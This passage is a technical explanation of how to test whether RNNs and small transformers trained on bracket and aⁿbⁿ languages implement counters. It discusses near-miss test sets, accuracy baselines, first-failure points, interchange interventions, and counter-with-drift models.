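The last row comes from an experiment in which Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to produce as many response symbols as they had read demonstration symbols. Partway through a string, they replaced the transformer's latest internal vector after the first layer with one from a different string. A machine with a running count would have continued from the new count. In 96.4% of trials, the transformers continued as they would have without the replacement, so they must have computed each step from the earlier symbols. These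 transformers do not contain an up-and-down counter, although one would give the same answers.

Checking an extracted machine against the network means running both on the same strings and counting disagreements, regardless of which is right. This differs from checking the machine against the language, which means comparing its answers with the language's definition. Both checks can use the same test strings, but the choice of strings matters a great deal.

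### Near misses

Random strings are a poor test because so few of them belong to the language. The number of balanced strings with n pairs of brackets is (2n)!/(n!(n+1)!), which is 16,796 for n = 10. For strings of length 20, this gives:

| Language | Correct strings | All strings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 16,796 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 62 |
| Dyck-2 | 17,199,104 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 in 64,000 |
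| aⁿbⁿ | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 in about a million |

A network that rejects everything would score 98.4% at recognizing balanced brackets on random strings of 20 round brackets. For aⁿbⁿ, a small DFA that accepts any run of a's followed by any run of b's has no counter, yet it is wrong on only 20 of the roughly one million strings of length 20, an accuracy of 99.998%.

Near misses expose this DFA at once. For aⁿbⁿ, they include aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ and aⁿbⁿ⁻¹ for every n. For Dyck-2, a useful near miss swaps two neighbouring closing brackets of different types, turning `([])` into `([)]`. Each bracket type still has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network that accepts the altered string may be keeping two counts instead of a stack.

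The proportion of test strings that belong to the language also affects how to interpret accuracy. In the tests that Weiss and colleagues ran on their LSTMs and GRUs, each letter's count was within 2 of n. If all the offsets from −2 to 2 were equally likely, one string in 5 belonged to aⁿbⁿ and one in 25 to aⁿbⁿcⁿ. A machine that rejected every string would then score 80% on the first language and 96% on the second. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the GRU's 86.9% is below that 96% baseline, and the LSTM's 98.6% is less than three points above it.

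*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) avoids the problem by first choosing each label, "correct" or "incorrect" with equal probability, and then generating a string of the required length to match the label. Reporting error rates separately for correct and incorrect strings also works.

Another baseline comes from Dave and colleagues, who tested LSTMs with random recurrent weights. On Dyck-1, where the incorrect strings were edited versions of correct ones, these LSTMs averaged 72.3%, compared with 82.9% for fully trained LSTMs. A network can therefore get most of the trained LSTMs' score without learning a counter.

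### Length, depth and the first failure

A single accuracy figure doesn't show where a network stops following the machine, so it is better to report the first failure, as El-Naggar and colleagues did. Each of their test strings repeated a block of j opening brackets followed by j closing ones until it reached 2,000 symbols. They varied j from 10 to 1,000, which changed the nesting depth but not the length.

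The position of the failure also shows whether the network's count is too low or too high. A network that fails shortly before the true count returns to zero has reached zero too early, as most of the LSTMs did. A network that fails exactly at that point still has some count left, so its downward steps are too small. Most of the ReLU networks failed this way, although some failed earlier.

Validation loss is not a reliable substitute for finding a network's first failure, though it takes less computation. El-Naggar and colleagues compared the two measures on 60 snapshots of each type of network, taken at different stages of training. The loss explained 51% of the variation in the point of first failure for LSTMs, 22% for GRUs and 9% for ReLU networks.

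A report on an extracted machine would give, for each depth, the length of the shortest string on which the machine and the network disagree. One number is enough for aⁿbⁿ, because length and depth rise together, but Dyck-1 needs a separate number for each depth.

### Malformed strings

The bracket strings in these tests were all valid. El-Naggar and colleagues point out that such a test cannot show whether a network accepts Dyck-1, because no closing bracket ever comes before its opening bracket. A network that only compares the number of opening and closing brackets would accept all 184,756 strings with ten round brackets of each kind, though only one in 11 of those strings is correctly nested.

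In their later paper, El-Naggar and colleagues explain that a single linear unit cannot do better, because it would have to treat negative counts differently from positive ones to reject `)(`, whose count ends at zero. Valid strings do not expose this defect because their count never goes below zero. The two-rule grammar in the first table did not show a similar defect in the transformer behind it, which accepted many unbalanced strings.

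A test set should include strings that break each rule of the language separately. For example, `aabbab` for aⁿbⁿ and `())(` for Dyck-1 have the right totals in the wrong order. If the extracted machine is meant to describe the network's answers on all strings, it has to reproduce the network's behaviour on malformed ones, even if the network was trained only on valid strings.

A handwritten list of test strings will miss errors that nobody expected. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their directed search for counterexamples found in 1.6 seconds that the LSTM accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

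### Changing the count inside the network

All of these tests use only the network's outputs. To find out whether a cell holds the count, one has to change the cell's value and see what the network does next.

In the invented LSTM from the counter-reading example, the counting cell has a step size of 0.70, so it holds about 3.5 after `aaaaa`. Adding three steps, or 2.1, raises it to about 5.6. If the cell is the counter, the network should now reject after five, six and seven b's and accept after eight. If the network still accepts after five, it does not use the cell, even though the cell's value tracks the true count.

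An interchange intervention is a more careful version of this test. Instead of adding a chosen amount, it copies a value that the network produced on another string:

1. Run the network on a source string, such as `aaaaaaa`, and save the part of the state that supposedly holds the count, here 7.
2. Run it on a target string, such as `aaaab`, where the count is 3, and overwrite the same part of the state with the saved value.
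3. Make the same change in the extracted machine. Its counter goes from 3 to 7, and its control state stays at q_b.
4. Let both continue. The machine now requires seven more b's, and the trial succeeds if the network does too.

The source string is still in its a's while the target has reached its b's, so this trial also tests whether the network stores the count separately from the phase. If the copied part also contained the phase, the network might behave as though it could still read more a's.

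Grant and colleagues' copying experiments on GRUs and LSTMs, described earlier, were tests of this kind. A trial counted as a success only if the network got every remaining symbol right, including the end marker. They used 10,000 copying trials to find the combinations of units that carried the count, and tested the result on 1,000 others. Without separate test trials, a high score could mean only that the search had fitted its own examples.

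They also checked whether the method would confirm any program it was given. The general linear map had scored over 95% with two counting programs. With a third, it scored only 72.2% on GRUs that saw different symbols in the two halves of the string and 89.4% on GRUs that saw the same symbol in both. The method can therefore tell some programs apart, but because a program that fits less well can still score 89%, a high score means little without rival programs to compare it with.

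In GRUs of several sizes, task accuracy and the success rate of copying began to rise at about the same point in training and levelled off together. This suggests that the count was part of how the GRUs solved the task from early on. If they had first learned another solution and replaced it later, copying would probably have lagged behind accuracy.

When copying fails, the machine may be wrong, or the test may be too weak to find a variable that is there. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) shows a way to check. Replacing the variable for a single symbol did not work on GRUs with fewer than 512 units. The researchers then trained GRUs that did not receive their own earlier outputs while generating a sequence, which made it less useful to store symbols in pairs. The same test worked on these GRUs with as few as 128 units.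 This showed that the test could find single-symbol variables in small networks, so the earlier failures more likely reflected how those networks stored the sequence. For counters, an LSTM with hand-set weights could be used for the same check, because its count is in a known place.

### Finite automaton or counter machine

Even if an extracted machine passes these tests up to some length, there is still a dispute about what kind of machine the network is. As explained earlier, a network with fixed precision is strictly a finite automaton. On this view, a counter machine is a false idealisation of the network, because it implies that the network succeeds at every length.

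Dave and colleagues argue that recurrent networks operate mainly as state machines. They give a theorem that, for strings up to a fixed length, a tanh network can handle aⁿbⁿcⁿ purely by moving between states, as a DFA would. But every finite set of strings is regular, so the theorem does not show which method a trained network uses. El-Naggar and colleagues make a stronger point against the view that these networks work as counters. Exact counting in an LSTM relies on saturated gates, and when they briefly inspected their trained networks, they found saturation in only a few.

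Weiss and colleagues defend the counter view by arguing that their LSTM learned the essence of counting but implemented it imprecisely. Merrill's theory assumes that gates saturate completely, which Merrill concedes is not entirely faithful to real networks. However, Merrill also proves that if an architecture accepts a language in this idealised limit, then for any chosen length some ordinary weights make it correct on all shorter strings. The counter machine therefore describes what an LSTM can approach as its weights improve, but we cannot infer from it how far one trained LSTM will count.

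The finite-automaton view is true but explains little here, because it applies equally to the LSTM that counted to 256 and to the GRU that began accepting an extra b after n = 38. The exact DFA would be too large to write down, so in practice one would use something like the 514-state machine, which is also an idealisation.

A third option is a counter with drift. For Weiss and colleagues' LSTM, suppose that each a adds one step, each b removes 0.00195 of a step less than that, and the network accepts if the final value is within half a step of zero. The three descriptions then give different answers beyond n = 256:

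| String | LSTM | 514-state DFA | Exact counter | Counter with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a¹⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰ | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| a¹⁰⁰b¹⁰¹ | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| a²⁶⁰b²⁶⁰ | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| a²⁶⁰b²⁶¹ | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| a¹⁰⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰² | not reported | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Only the counter with drift gets both strings at n = 260 right. It also predicts that the LSTM will switch from accepting one extra b to accepting two at about n = 768. Weiss and colleagues report that the LSTM accepted one extra b "for a while", but do not give the length at which it stopped doing so.

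A DFA enlarged to include the strings with one extra b from n = 257 to 768 would need 1,539 states, and finding out which strings to include would require running the network first. Apart from the acceptance range, the counter with drift needs only one more number than the exact counter.

That number came from the failure at n = 256, though, so matching that failure is not a successful prediction. A fair test would measure the cell's average steps on strings with n up to 100, then use them to predict where the network will first fail and whether it will accept too many b's or too few there. After 300 a's and 300 b's, the predicted error is 0.585 of a step. A causal test could subtract this amount from the cell. If the network then accepts the string, drift in that cell caused the rejection. If the network still rejects it, the error must lie at least partly elsewhere, perhaps in another cell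 or the classifier.

The weights of El-Naggar and colleagues' linear unit directly show the drift. When they trained such units to decide whether a string had more opening than closing brackets, the closing step was larger on average than the opening step, and the gap was smaller in units trained on longer strings.

A constant drift does not describe every network that miscounts. At n = 150, Weiss and colleagues' GRU had begun accepting strings with one and two extra b's but still accepted the correct string, so it probably accepted at least three different numbers of b's. Drift would change which number is accepted, not how many numbers are, so this GRU seems to have stopped distinguishing neighbouring counts. A DFA in which large counts share states would describe that error better than a counter.
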